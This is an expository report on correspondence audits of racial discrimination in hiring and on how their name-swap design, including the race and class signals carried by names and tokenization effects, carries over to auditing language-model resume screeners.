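# Correspondence audits with matched resumes as a model for auditing language-model resume screeners

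## How a correspondence audit works

A correspondence audit is a field experiment for detecting discrimination in hiring. Researchers send employers fictitious applications that are alike except for a signal of race or gender, usually the applicant's name, and compare how often employers respond to each group. Social scientists have used the method since about 1970, at first mainly in the United Kingdom, and many studies now use it.

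Employers increasingly use software to sort applications, and some of that software runs on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers have therefore begun to audit these models. In a name-swap audit, they give a model the same resume under different names and compare the results. In this report, "screener" means the recruiter or model that decides which applicants advance.

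### Why researchers invent applicants

Suppose a survey shows that White workers earn more than Black workers with the same schooling and years of experience. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, argue that researchers can't infer discrimination from such a comparison, because employers know more about applicants than researchers do. An employer sees the whole resume and may hold an interview, while the survey records only a few characteristics. Two workers who look alike in the survey may therefore have looked quite different to the person hiring. Such unrecorded differences can create a gap where employers treated everyone alike, or hide one where they did not. Recording more characteristics would help somewhat, but researchers can't tell when they have recorded everything the employer knew.

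Occasionally a change in hiring practice allows a better comparison, but such changes are hard to find. Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse compared how women fared before and after orchestras introduced blind auditions. Other researchers sent pairs of trained actors, one White and one Black or Hispanic, to interview for the same jobs. They matched the actors on height, weight, dialect and dress, but people differ in many other ways. The actors also knew the study's purpose and could bias an interview without meaning to. Because actors cost money, each study used only a few pairs, so one badly matched pair could account for the result.

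Paper applicants avoid most of this. The researchers write everything the employer will see, and then let chance decide which name goes on top. To see why chance matters, write Y(W) for an employer's response to a given application if it carries a White-sounding name, and Y(B) for the response if it carries a Black-sounding one, with 1 for a contact and 0 for silence. The effect of the name on that application is Y(W) − Y(B). Nobody can observe this number, since the employer sees the application once, under one name. But if a coin toss picks the name, the applications with White names and those with Black names will have, on average, the same experience, the same schools, the same typing errors, and the same everything else, including features that the researchers never thought to record. The average of Y(W) − Y(B) can then be estimated with simple subtraction:

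contact gap = share of White-named applications contacted − share of Black-named applications contacted

The contact gap is measured in percentage points, and a positive value means that employers contacted applicants with White names more often. A name may convey social class as well as race to its reader, and assigning names by coin toss does not separate the two.

### Boston and Chicago, 2001–2002

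Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment is the model for most later ones. They began with real resumes from two job-search websites, all more than six months old, and removed names and contact details. Before assigning new names, they sorted the resumes into higher and lower quality, then widened the difference by adding a few extras to the better ones, such as volunteer work, a certificate or an honour. They never added all the extras to one resume, to avoid making the applicant look overqualified. They then moved the resumes between cities, for example by giving a Boston resume Chicago schools and employers, so that the fictitious applicants did not resemble real local job seekers too closely.

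To find names borne mostly by members of one racial group, Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to rank each name by the ratio of its frequency in one group to its frequency in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago, thirty per name, to guess the race of a person with that name, and dropped the few names that respondents did not readily associate with one group. The resulting applicants had names like Emily Walsh, Greg Baker, Lakisha Washington and Jamal Jones.

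Between July 2001 and May 2002 the team answered more than 1,300 advertisements in the Sunday *Boston Globe* and *Chicago Tribune* for jobs in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. For most advertisements, they faxed four resumes, two of higher and two of lower quality. At each quality level, one resume chosen at random carried a Black name and the other a White name. The researchers varied the fonts, layouts and cover letters so that the four applications would not look related. They set up a voice mailbox with its own number for each combination of race, sex, city and resume quality, and counted a contact whenever an employer phoned or e-mailed to invite the applicant to an interview.

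The researchers sent 4,870 resumes, half with White-sounding names and half with Black-sounding names. Employers contacted 9.65% of the White-named applicants and 6.45% of the Black-named ones, a contact gap of 3.20 percentage points. The researchers estimated that a White name raised the contact rate as much as eight more years of experience would. Employers contacted White-named applicants 49% more often in Chicago and 50% more often in Boston. The gap was no smaller among employers who advertised themselves as equal opportunity employers.

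In the same data, the two groups fared equally at 88% of advertisements, including the 83% where the employer contacted nobody. The whole contact gap comes from the remaining 12%, where employers favoured the White names at 111 advertisements and the Black names at 46.

The study's other famous finding concerns the better resumes. Bertrand and Mullainathan measured quality by their own judgement and by a statistical prediction. For the prediction, they used a third of the sample to learn which resume features attracted contacts, then split the other two thirds at the median prediction.

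| How the authors sorted resumes | Names | Lower quality | Higher quality | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | White | 8.50% | 10.79% | 2.29 |
| Own judgement | Black | 6.19% | 6.70% | 0.51 |
| Statistical prediction | White | 7.18% | 13.60% | 6.42 |
| Statistical prediction | Black | 5.37% | 8.60% | 3.23 |

On either measure, a better resume helped White names more, so the contact gap was wider among strong applicants than among weak ones. If employers were using race to fill in for missing information about skill, one might have expected the gap to be narrower among strong applicants. The experiment provides strong evidence that Black names got fewer replies on average, but much weaker evidence that they gained less from better credentials. The two gains in the first pair of rows differ by 1.78 points, or about 1.1 standard errors treating the resumes as independent.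 In the second pair, the difference is about 1.6 standard errors. Neither difference would pass a conventional significance test, so the lower return on credentials is plausible but uncertain.

The outcome measure is also crude, as the authors admit. It records invitations to interview rather than hiring or wages. The study also covers only jobs advertised in newspapers, and people find work in other ways too.

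### Which employers discriminate

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent at most four resumes per advertisement, so they could measure discrimination across employers on average but learn very little about any one employer. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, designed their experiment to measure it at individual companies. They chose 108 companies from among the Fortune 500 and their subsidiaries, each with its own hiring website, and applied to up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, every job in a different county. They planned to send eight applications to each job in four pairs, with a day or two between pairs to avoid raising suspicion. In every pair, one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one.

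The first names came from the Boston and Chicago list, plus names from North Carolina speeding tickets for which more than 90% of the people with the name were of one race. Surnames came from the 2010 census. Combining them gave about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex, enough that no two applications to the same company shared a name.

Software drew each applicant's sex, age, school, work history and other details at random and independently of race, so the two members of a pair differed in more than race. One might be a woman of 50 with an associate degree and the other a man of 25 without one. These differences even out between the racial groups over tens of thousands of applications, but not within a single pair, so one pair's results can't show whether race affected the outcome.

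The applications went out in five waves between 2019 and 2021, with a break in the first months of the pandemic. Some vacancies closed early, which left 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs. Employers contacted 25.1% of the White-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones within 30 days. After adjusting for the other characteristics on the applications, the region and the wave, Kline and colleagues estimated a contact gap of 2.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.17.

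That gap is somewhat smaller than the 2004 gap in percentage points, 2.1 against 3.2, but far smaller in proportion. White names had a 50% advantage in the older study and about a 9% advantage in this one. Most of that proportional drop comes from a higher overall reply rate. Large companies filling entry-level jobs replied to nearly a quarter of all applications, about three times the earlier rate, so a similar number of lost contacts is a much smaller share of the total. Anyone who compares audits, of people or of models, needs to check whether a gap is reported in percentage points or as a proportion.

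The main result concerns the differences between companies. Estimating these takes some care, because each company's measured gap contains sampling noise, and noise alone would make identical companies look different. Kline and colleagues therefore subtract it:

variance of true gaps ≈ variance of measured gaps − average squared standard error

After a further small correction for the number of companies, the remaining standard deviation of the gap across companies is 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average gap. Some companies hardly distinguished between the names, while a few favoured White names by more than 5 points. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the fifth with the smallest gaps for less than 5%. The evidence was strong enough to identify 23 companies as discriminators, with no more than about 5% of them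 expected to be mistakes.

An audit that reported only the average would have found no gender discrimination, because men and women received replies at practically the same rate across all companies. But some employers favoured men and others favoured women, so the gender gap in reply rates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between companies, larger than for race.

Of the 108 companies, 83 ran their hiring websites through outside providers, some of which advertise automated screening. Kline and colleagues found that racial gaps varied little between providers, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and concluded that the platforms were not an important cause of the differences between companies. They put the providers' share of the variation at 0.1%. This looks like a misplaced decimal, because a standard deviation of 0.6 against one of 1.85 across companies implies about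 10%. Their conclusion probably still holds, since industry explains more than half of the variation, but the platforms still explain some of it.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognises two kinds of employment discrimination, and the audit captures one of them. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute such as race or sex. Disparate impact arises when a rule does not mention a protected attribute but selects one group at a much lower rate. Kline and colleagues illustrate the pair with two lawsuits that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, brought in 2019. In one, employees of a retail chain had told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for sales positions, which is disparate treatment. In the other, a trucking company required a physical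 abilities test that allegedly screened out women, which is disparate impact. An employer may defend a rule of the second sort by showing that it is a valid measure of what the job requires. The official *Questions & Answers* on the federal guidelines for selection procedures trace this principle to the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*

A correspondence audit measures disparate treatment. If an employer ranked resumes on quality alone and contacted everyone above some bar, both sets of names would be contacted equally often, because random assignment gives them equally good resumes. A contact gap therefore means that the name affected the decision. The gap does not identify the motive, which could be dislike of Black applicants, a belief about their average productivity, or an attempt to hit some target mix of interviewees. Kline and colleagues set out to measure disparate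 treatment whatever the motive.

The same feature makes the audit blind to disparate impact. The difference in selection rates between two groups of real applicants has two parts:

selection gap = effect of changing the name on the same resumes + effect of the groups' different resumes under the same name

Random assignment removes the part of the gap that comes from differences between the groups' records. Suppose a screener rejects everyone who has been out of work for six months or more, and that 20% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants have such a spell on their record. The rule passes 80% of White applicants and 70% of Black applicants. A correspondence audit spreads these spells equally across both sets of names, so it finds no gap in contact rates.

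The EEOC's 2023 guidance on hiring algorithms addressed disparate impact and expressly left aside disparate treatment, which is what name-based audits test for. Disparate-impact law is now under political pressure. The EEOC projected in its regulatory agenda that it would rescind interpretive parts of the federal selection guidelines in November 2026, though it had issued no final rule when the National Law Review described the plan. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the agency, defends disparate-impact law in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) on the ground that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. If she is right about how these tools fail, a screener could pass every name-swap audit and still reject qualified applicants.

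### Putting a language model in the employer's place

A language model takes in text and produces text. When used as a screener, it receives a job description, a resume and an instruction (the prompt) about what to do with them. Its output depends on the instruction.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) prompt a model to act as a hiring manager. They give it the company, title, location and date of a real job posting, along with one candidate's profile, and ask it to answer only "yes" or "no" on whether the candidate should get a phone screen. They used about 6,000 entry-level postings, chosen to resemble the companies in Kline and colleagues' experiment, and made four Black-White pairs of profiles for each, or 24,024 pairs in all. As in audits of employers, the contact gap is the share of White-named profiles that got a "yes" minus the share of Black-named profiles that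 did.

Other audits collect scores, rankings or summaries. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an audit by An and colleagues in which models scored more than 360,000 randomised resumes, and one by Wilson and Caliskan of software that retrieves resumes and ranks them by their similarity to a text. To turn a score or a ranking into a contact gap, the auditor has to add a cut-off, such as everyone above 80 or the first ten on the list, and the size of the gap may depend on the cut-off chosen. In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), the model writes a summary of each resume, so the name can affect the description used in a later decision.

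In all these cases, the auditor attaches different names to a base profile, which is a resume without a name. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) treats the move to language models as changing only what is being audited. That is fair for the causal logic, because the auditor still varies the name, holds the rest fixed and compares the outcomes.

An auditor can match applications more closely when testing a language model than when testing an employer. An employer who received the same resume twice under two names would notice, so Kline and colleagues had to vary their applicants and rely on averages. A model that handles each request separately does not retain the first copy when it reads the second, so Gao and colleagues could make their pairs identical in everything but the name. They present this as following Kline and colleagues, though the match is closer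 than any field experiment could risk. The auditor also sees the outcomes under both names, Y(W) and Y(B), for the same application, which nobody can do with a human employer. Gao and colleagues set the model's temperature, which governs how much chance enters into its choice of words, to zero, so that a different answer within a pair should come from the name. The work is also cheap enough that they could run the full set of profiles through fourteen models.

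A name-swap audit of a language model doesn't involve an employer. Kline and colleagues recorded how companies responded to applications, with whatever mixture of software, recruiters and local managers each company used. In a name-swap audit, the researcher picks the model, writes the prompt and decides what counts as success, and no employer calls the candidate back. The measured gap is therefore specific to that model and prompt. A company's own system may use other instructions, and may pass the model's recommendation to a recruiter who can overrule it. Recruiters may not overrule it often. In an experiment by Wilson and colleagues, also described in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, 528 participants screened resumes alongside a simulated model with racial preferences and followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

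## What names tell human readers besides race

A contact gap shows that employers responded to the names, but not what they inferred from them. An employer who passes over Lakisha Washington may be reacting to her race, or may have guessed from the name that she grew up poor. Researchers who attribute the whole gap to race assume that the names did not also change employers' beliefs about other traits, such as childhood poverty. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) call this assumption information equivalence in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*.

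### Information equivalence

Dafoe and colleagues wrote about survey experiments, in which people read about an invented situation and say how they would respond. A recruiter with an invented resume is in much the same position. Write Z for the name on the resume, with 1 for a Black-sounding name and 0 for a White-sounding one. Write D for what a given reader believes about the applicant's race, and B for what that reader believes about everything else the resume leaves open, such as the applicant's upbringing. Information equivalence holds if, for every reader,

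B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

Changing the name may change D but must not change B, so that the name affects the decision only through the belief about race. If the name also changes B, the contact gap still correctly measures the name's effect, but, as Dafoe and colleagues point out, that effect need not be related to the effect of believed race. A name-signal confound, meaning anything besides race that differs between the two sets of names, could enlarge, shrink or reverse the gap.

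The name also has to change D. Suppose information equivalence holds, and no reader takes a Black-sounding name as a sign that the applicant is White. Then

contact gap = share of readers whose belief about race changes with the name × average effect of that belief on those readers

If only half of the readers recognize the race a name is meant to signal, the audit detects only half of the discrimination it would have found if all of them had.

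There is good reason to expect trouble with B, because people fill gaps in a description with what they believe about the world. Dafoe and colleagues told 3,080 Americans about a country building nuclear weapons, and described it at random as a democracy or not. Those who read that it was a democracy were more likely to think it rich, mostly White, mostly Christian and allied with the United States. In the version with no further details, the two groups differed on all ten background questions. Researchers call such questions placebo tests, because the answers should not differ if information equivalence holds.

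### How clearly a name signals race

For a long time, few audits checked either half of the assumption. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) found 89 audits since 1970 that signalled race through names. Fewer than one in five tested how people read the names. More than a third reused the Boston and Chicago names, or a list that Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner published in 2005.

Gaddis therefore ran a much larger test. Over the year to August 2015, 7,881 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, read 20 first names each and typed the race or ethnicity they associated with each one. Some saw only first names, while others saw them with a surname. The names came from New York birth records for 1994 to 2012, which list mothers' race and education. With two exceptions, Gaddis classed a name as Black if most of the children given it had Black mothers.

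Respondents read the Black names as Black 74.7% of the time. How often they did so depended heavily on which mothers chose the name:

| Education of the mothers who chose the name | Black names read as Black | White names read as White |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of names | 91.8% | 64.0% |
| Middle half | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| Highest quarter | 59.5% | 75.7% |

(The percentages for White names are low partly because some respondents saw them with Black or Hispanic surnames. With no surname, the figure was 87.3%.)

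People recognise Black names most easily when the names are favoured by less educated mothers, and White names most easily when they are favoured by more educated mothers. An auditor who picks the most recognisable names for each group will therefore tend to compare working-class Black names with middle-class White ones, which worsens the confounding of race with class.

Birth records can mislead an auditor who chooses names by race alone. About 92% of the New York children named DaQuan had Black mothers, as did about 92% of those named Jabari, so the names look interchangeable. But only 12.8% of DaQuans' mothers had been to college, compared with 56.8% of Jabaris'. Gaddis estimated that, among names with the same racial make-up, the odds of respondents reading a name as Black were about 6.6 times as high in the lowest quarter of mothers' education as in the highest. More than 95% of respondents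 read DaQuan as Black when it came with a Black surname. If the two names belong to those two quarters, as their figures suggest, a 95% rate for DaQuan would imply roughly 74% for Jabari.

This makes it hard to test for class by comparing names within a racial group. Suppose employers care only about race, and contact applicants 4 percentage points less often if they believe them to be Black. Names that 91.8% of readers recognise as Black would then produce a gap of 3.7 points, and names that 59.5% recognise would produce a gap of 2.4 points. The gap would be a third smaller because fewer employers recognised the applicants as Black, but an auditor might conclude that employers discriminate less against middle-class Black applicants.

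Surnames also affect how strongly a name signals race. Respondents read Black first names as Black 75.0% of the time with no surname, 82.5% with a Black surname and 66.5% with a White one. But auditors have few Black surnames to choose from, because only nine of the 1,000 most common American surnames belong mostly to Black people. About 90% of people named Washington are Black, compared with 53% of people named Jackson, which Bertrand and Mullainathan also used.

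The signal also depends a little on the reader. Black respondents recognised 79.6% of the Black names, White respondents 75.1% and Asian respondents 67.7%. Respondents were answering a question about race, whereas recruiters skimming resumes are not, so recognition may well be lower in a real audit.

### What readers infer about class

Gaddis reports that Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt (2004) found in California birth records that distinctively Black names were more common in lower-income neighbourhoods and among less educated parents. But an audit's results depend on what readers believe about these names, and readers could be unaware of the pattern or exaggerate it.

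In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) ran five surveys with 11,530 respondents in all, covering 1,000 combinations of first and last names. In three of the surveys, respondents guessed the education and income of a person with a given name. On average, they guessed similar incomes and at least a bachelor's degree for White and Asian names, less income and education for Black names, and the least of both for Hispanic names. In a fourth survey, respondents assigned a social class to 200 first names, each paired with a surname. On average, they put White names between middle and upper class, and Black names between middle class and lower or working class.

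In the three surveys on education and income, everyone answered a question about race first, which could have prompted them to think in racial stereotypes. The fourth survey asked only about class and produced a similar pattern, so question order probably doesn't explain the result. But that survey still told people to think about class, and Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge that nobody prompts a hiring manager in this way. The surveys show that readers hold these associations, but not whether employers act on them.

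A resume states the applicant's education, and the fifth survey tested whether that information overrides the class people infer from a name. Its 1,858 respondents were told that a named person had a high school degree, a bachelor's degree from a state school or a bachelor's degree from an Ivy League university. They still placed Black names in a lower class than White names when the person had a high school or state school degree. The difference was much smaller for an Ivy League degree, but it didn't vanish. Most applicants in an audit of entry-level jobs don't have a degree comparable to an Ivy League one, so their resumes probably leave much of the class difference in place.

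### Whether class is a confound or part of race

Some scholars think audits should not treat class as a contaminant to be removed. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, argue that race is a bundle of properties rather than a single one. A summary quoted by Wasow (2015), in *Race as a ‘Bundle of Sticks’ featured on Vox*, lists skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status. An experiment can vary some of these elements even though it can't vary the whole of a person's race. If class is one of them, an auditor who holds class constant measures the effect of only part of race.

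Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, make a similar argument about how readers perceive race. Because nobody can change an applicant's actual race, many researchers follow Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, and study the effect of perceived race. But if an employer who perceives an applicant as Black thereby also perceives the applicant as poor, then holding perceived class fixed removes part of the perception being studied. The basic model of Dafoe and colleagues assumes that D (here, perceived race) doesn't affect B (here, perceived class), which is the point in dispute. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that researchers can't choose their controls on statistical grounds alone, and also need to say what they take race to be and which differences in treatment they consider unfair.

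Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, accepts that race may be a social construct but objects to treating a name as one of the components of race. A name matters to an employer as a sign of race, much as a certificate matters to the buyer of a painting as a sign that the painting is genuine. One can't turn a forgery into an original, so to learn whether authenticity raises the price, one would change the certificate. On this account, an audit is a fairly clean test of discrimination as long as the auditor replaces the applicant's name with one the applicant would plausibly have had as a member of the other group.

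Black Americans come from poorer families than White Americans on average. If the names in an audit reflected only that average difference, a workable middle course would be to treat the class signal as part of race. Any class difference beyond the average would still be a confound. Bertrand and Mullainathan make a related point in a footnote. In their data on births in Massachusetts between 1970 and 1986, 83.9% of White girls and 70.2% of Black girls had mothers who had finished high school, a difference of 13.7 percentage points. Among girls with the names used in the experiment, the figures were 91.7% and 61.0%, a difference of 30.7 points. For boys, the difference was 14.6 points in the population and 25.0 among those with the experiment's names. The names therefore roughly doubled the real class difference, as measured by mothers' schooling, and even someone who counts class as part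 of race should want to know whether the excess affected the results.

### Checks inside the field experiments

Bertrand and Mullainathan thought that social background mattered little, because employers did not favour names with better-educated mothers, as they would if they used names to guess at background. Among the Black women's names, for example, 70.2% of mothers of Kenyas had a high school degree, compared with 31.3% for Latonya, but employers contacted 8.7% of applicants named Kenya and 9.1% of those named Latonya. Aisha had the best-educated mothers of the nine names and the lowest contact rate, at 2.2%. The table gives the rank correlation between contact rate and mothers' education in each group. A positive correlation would support the social background explanation.

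| Names | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| White women | −0.32 | .40 |
| Black women | −0.38 | .31 |
| White men | −0.03 | .95 |
| Black men | −0.60 | .12 |

All four correlations are negative. Weak recognition of the names probably isn't hiding a class effect, since about 90% or more of the people in the Chicago street survey identified each Black name correctly. Bertrand and Mullainathan add that a better address should have helped applicants with Black names more than the others if employers were worried about a poor background, but it did not. They also checked whether employers were avoiding unfamiliar names, and found no consistent tendency for more common names to do better.

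Kline and colleagues ran a different test on far more data, checking whether contact rates varied among first names of the same race and sex by more than chance would produce, whatever the reason. The p-value was about .24, and the same test on surnames within each race gave about .13. They took these results to suggest that distinctive names mainly convey race and gender.

A p-value of .24 means that if first names had no effect beyond race and sex, chance would still produce differences at least this large about a quarter of the time. This doesn't show that names have no further effect, because a test too weak to detect a real effect could also produce this p-value.

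The Boston and Chicago test was weak. With nine names in a group, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 to pass the usual 5% threshold, so the test would usually miss a moderately strong relationship. The contact rates were also very noisy. Each man's name appeared on only about 70 resumes, so the rate for a Black man's name has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points. Those rates ran from 3.0% for Rasheed to 9.6% for Jermaine, and much of that spread may be luck. Bertrand and Mullainathan warn that a larger sample might have revealed a pattern. In one of their four groups, Black women, they could reject the hypothesis that all the names had the same effect. The negative correlations are evidence against a strong class effect, but they don't rule out a modest one.

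Kline and colleagues used 19 first names for each combination of race and sex, with about 1,100 applications per name, so the standard error for each name's contact rate was about 1.3 points. By a rough calculation that treats applications as independent, a joint test of all 76 names would have detected differences about 80% of the time if true contact rates among names of the same race and sex had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. If the standard deviation were half a point, the test would have missed the differences about three times in four. The contact gap itself was 2.1 points, so their result makes large differences between names unlikely but provides little evidence about small ones.

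Both checks compare names within a racial group, so even with a larger sample, neither could detect an inference that readers draw from every name in the group. Suppose an employer infers that applicants named Kenya and Latonya are both Black, and assumes that both grew up poor. The employer treats the two names the same, so the correlation between mothers' education and contact rates is zero, even though class accounts for part of the gap. Some of the results from Crabtree and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. When they pooled their three surveys on education and income, only seven of the 40 first names differed significantly from their racial group's average in perceived education, and only five in perceived income. This evidence too rests partly on a failure to reject the null hypothesis, and their survey of 200 first names found a much wider spread. But if readers mostly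 infer class from the racial group rather than the individual name, correlating mothers' education with contact rates is the wrong way to test for an effect of class.

### An audit that signalled race by surname

Around 2016, three research teams ran audits in many of the same cities to see whether employers value degrees from for-profit colleges. The teams also varied the applicants' race, and Gaddis recounts that their results on race were quite different. One team, Darolia and colleagues (2016), gave its Black applicants generic or White first names with Black surnames, and found no racial discrimination.

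One could take this as evidence that class explains the gap in other audits. Parents choose a first name but usually pass on a surname, so readers can infer less about the parents' tastes from a surname. Perhaps employers in the other audits were reacting to what a name like Lakisha suggests about upbringing rather than to race itself.

Gaddis, who led one of the other two audits, raises the simpler possibility that employers didn't realise the applicants were Black. The survey of names supports this. Respondents read White first names as White 92.4% of the time with a White surname and 67.9% of the time with a Black one, so changing the surname changed only about a quarter of the answers. If believing an applicant is Black lowers the contact rate by 3 points, these names would produce a gap of around 0.7 points. Detecting that gap reliably would take about 17 times as many applications as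 detecting a 3-point gap.

Gaddis says the audits differed in other ways too, and the surnames in the survey may not have been the ones that Darolia and colleagues used. But with a signal this weak, one would expect a null result whether or not employers discriminate, so the result can't settle whether class or race drives the gap elsewhere. A pretest of the exact full names would have shown how much discrimination the audit could detect.

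### Controls and what they cost

Pretesting is the cheapest control, and auditors can start with the data that Elder and Hayes (2023) and Crabtree and colleagues (2023) have published on how people perceive large sets of names. In 2022, Crabtree and colleagues recommended that every study using names pretest them for whatever the researchers intend them to signal. Pretesting for race alone can do harm because it favours names like DaShawn and Tanisha, which readers recognise easily but associate with less educated families. A pretest also needs enough respondents. Bertrand and Mullainathan asked 30 people about each name, so a recognition rate of 65% could be off by 17 points either way. They kept Neil and Brendan, which only about two thirds of respondents took to be White. Because these pretests measure only people's perceptions, an auditor of language models has to test separately what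 a model associates with the names.

The auditor could instead choose Black and White names that suggest the same social class, but there are few of them. In the survey of 200 first names, Crabtree and colleagues found that respondents placed a few Black names above middle class and a few White names below it, but most of the two distributions did not overlap. Matching also makes race harder to recognise, because readers often fail to identify the Black names associated with educated mothers. If recognition falls from 91.8% to 59.5%, the audit needs about 2.4 times as many applications to detect the same discrimination. White names associated with less educated mothers are also hard to recognise, and only 55.6% of respondents read Cheyanne as White, even with a White surname. Crabtree and colleagues add that matching on class isolates the effect of race only if perceptions of race don't themselves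 cause perceptions of class, an assumption that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject.

An auditor can also keep the names and state the applicant's class in the resume. Dafoe and colleagues tried this in an experiment on attitudes to welfare, where the applicant had a name such as Emily or Latoya. Some respondents also read an assessment that rated the applicant's work as either poor or excellent. Their beliefs about work experience and criminal record differed less between the two applicants. But they still thought Latoya was more likely to have grown up poor, and they still made different guesses about whether each applicant would soon have another child. Stating a detail reduces differences in beliefs about that detail and closely related things, but not about the rest. Resumes already describe education and work, so this is less of a problem for hiring audits than for, say, audits of landlords,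 but few resumes mention childhood.

Adding more details has its own risks. A resume that lists every sign of a privileged upbringing may look odd for a cashier's job, and any discrimination it reveals may not extend to ordinary applicants. Dafoe and colleagues also show that a stated detail can strengthen an unwanted inference. If their survey had placed its nuclear-armed country in the Middle East, learning that the country was a democracy would have changed readers' guesses about its religion even more, because democracy and religion are more closely linked there. Their preferred remedy is to build a chance event into the story, such as an employee winning a childcare place in a lottery, so that readers have no reason to infer anything else. They concede that it's hard to imagine an equivalent for race, since no believable event assigns it at random.

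Using many names per group deals with the peculiarities of individual names. A name may remind recruiters of a celebrity, or look like a misspelling. If such quirks shift contact rates with a standard deviation of s, and the auditor uses k names in each racial group, they add an error to the contact gap of about

s × √(2/k)

Sending more applications under the same names doesn't reduce this error. With s at 1 percentage point, one name per group gives an error of 1.4 points, which could hide a gap of ordinary size. The 18 first names per race used in Boston and Chicago reduce it to 0.33 points, and the 38 that Kline and colleagues used reduce it to 0.23. But the formula covers only effects that vary from name to name. If readers think of all the Black names as working-class, averaging over even a thousand names won't remove the effect of that belief from the gap.

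For that shared belief, the most informative design varies race and class separately. One way to do this, which Crabtree and colleagues suggest, is to give both sets of names the same range of stated backgrounds. The auditor can then report the contact gap at each level of class. Someone who regards class as a confound can look at the gap among applicants with the same stated background. Someone who regards class as part of race can compare that gap with the one found when resumes don't state a background. This design needs a larger sample to be as precise. With three levels of class and the same total number of applications, the standard error of each gap is about 1.7 times as large, and comparisons between the gaps are even less precise.

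## What names carry into a language model

A recruiter would read Emily and Emilee as two spellings of one name, and an auditor who had matched them for race, sex and class would treat them as interchangeable. A language model may receive them in different forms, because a program called a tokenizer first cuts all text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) gives the example of a tokenizer that may keep Emily whole but split Emilee into "Emi" and "lee". Names that match for human readers may therefore not match for a model, which is a source of error that audits of human recruiters don't have.

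### How a tokenizer splits names

Every token in the vocabulary has a vector, a list of numbers that the model learns during training. The vector for Emily reflects the sentences in which that name appeared. For Emilee, the model starts from the vectors of two fragments, which can also occur in other words, and combines them as it processes the text. Developers build the vocabulary from strings of characters that are common in a sample of text, so common names often get their own token, while rare names are usually split. Vocabularies also differ between models. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, point out that Nancy is one token in Google's early language model BERT but two, "N" and "ancy", in OpenAI's GPT-2.

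Suppose a screener's contact rate is δ percentage points higher for single-token names than for otherwise similar names in pieces. If a share p_W of the White names and a share p_B of the Black names are single tokens, the contact gap includes an error of

δ × (p_W − p_B)

For example, with shares of 47% and 18%, a δ of 3 points would add about 0.9 points to the gap. Using more names doesn't reduce this error, just as it doesn't reduce the error from a class signal shared by a whole group of names.

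### Early findings on rare names

Researchers first noticed the problem in models that are now obsolete. In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) counted how often 3,757 American first names occurred in the training text of four models, or in the closest available reconstruction. White men's names had the highest median frequency in every collection. In BERT, 61.9% of White men's names were single tokens, compared with 30.8% of White women's names and 8.1% of Black women's. The figure for Black men's names was 56.3%, close to that for White men's, so the pattern did not follow race alone.

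Wolfe and Caliskan then put every name into the same 1,000 sentences and measured how much each model's vector for the name changed from one sentence to the next. The vectors of rare names changed less, which suggests that the models adjusted them less to the surrounding text. A screener with this weakness might connect a rare name less closely with the resume beneath it, though the experiment involved no resumes.

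Two other results from that study are weaker. Wolfe and Caliskan concluded, using a second measure, that the models had overfitted rare names, meaning they had learned too much from the few sentences containing those names. Wolfe (2022) reported in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* that the supporting correlations were no longer significant once a programming error was corrected. The study also found that BERT associated the rarer minority names with unpleasant words, but the correlation was 0.49 with one list of words and −0.02 with a shorter list.

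An and Rudinger tested whether the number of tokens in a name matters separately from race and sex. They chose up to 30 names for each combination of race, sex and token count, 686 in all, and put them into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations whose correct answers don't depend on the name. For each name, they recorded which words in a wrong answer tended to mislead the model. With Nichelle in the question, for example, wrong answers containing the word "violent" misled it 183 times out of 5,457. They then tested whether a simple classifier could distinguish two groups of names using only these error patterns.

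Chance accuracy was 50%, and with BERT the classifier was right nearly every time for most pairs of groups. It could separate Black women's names from White women's names when all were single tokens, and Black women's names with one token from those with three. The results for GPT-2 and a third model were weaker. High accuracy shows that the differences were consistent, but they could still have been small. The experiment separates token count from race and sex but not from frequency, because names with their own token are usually more common.

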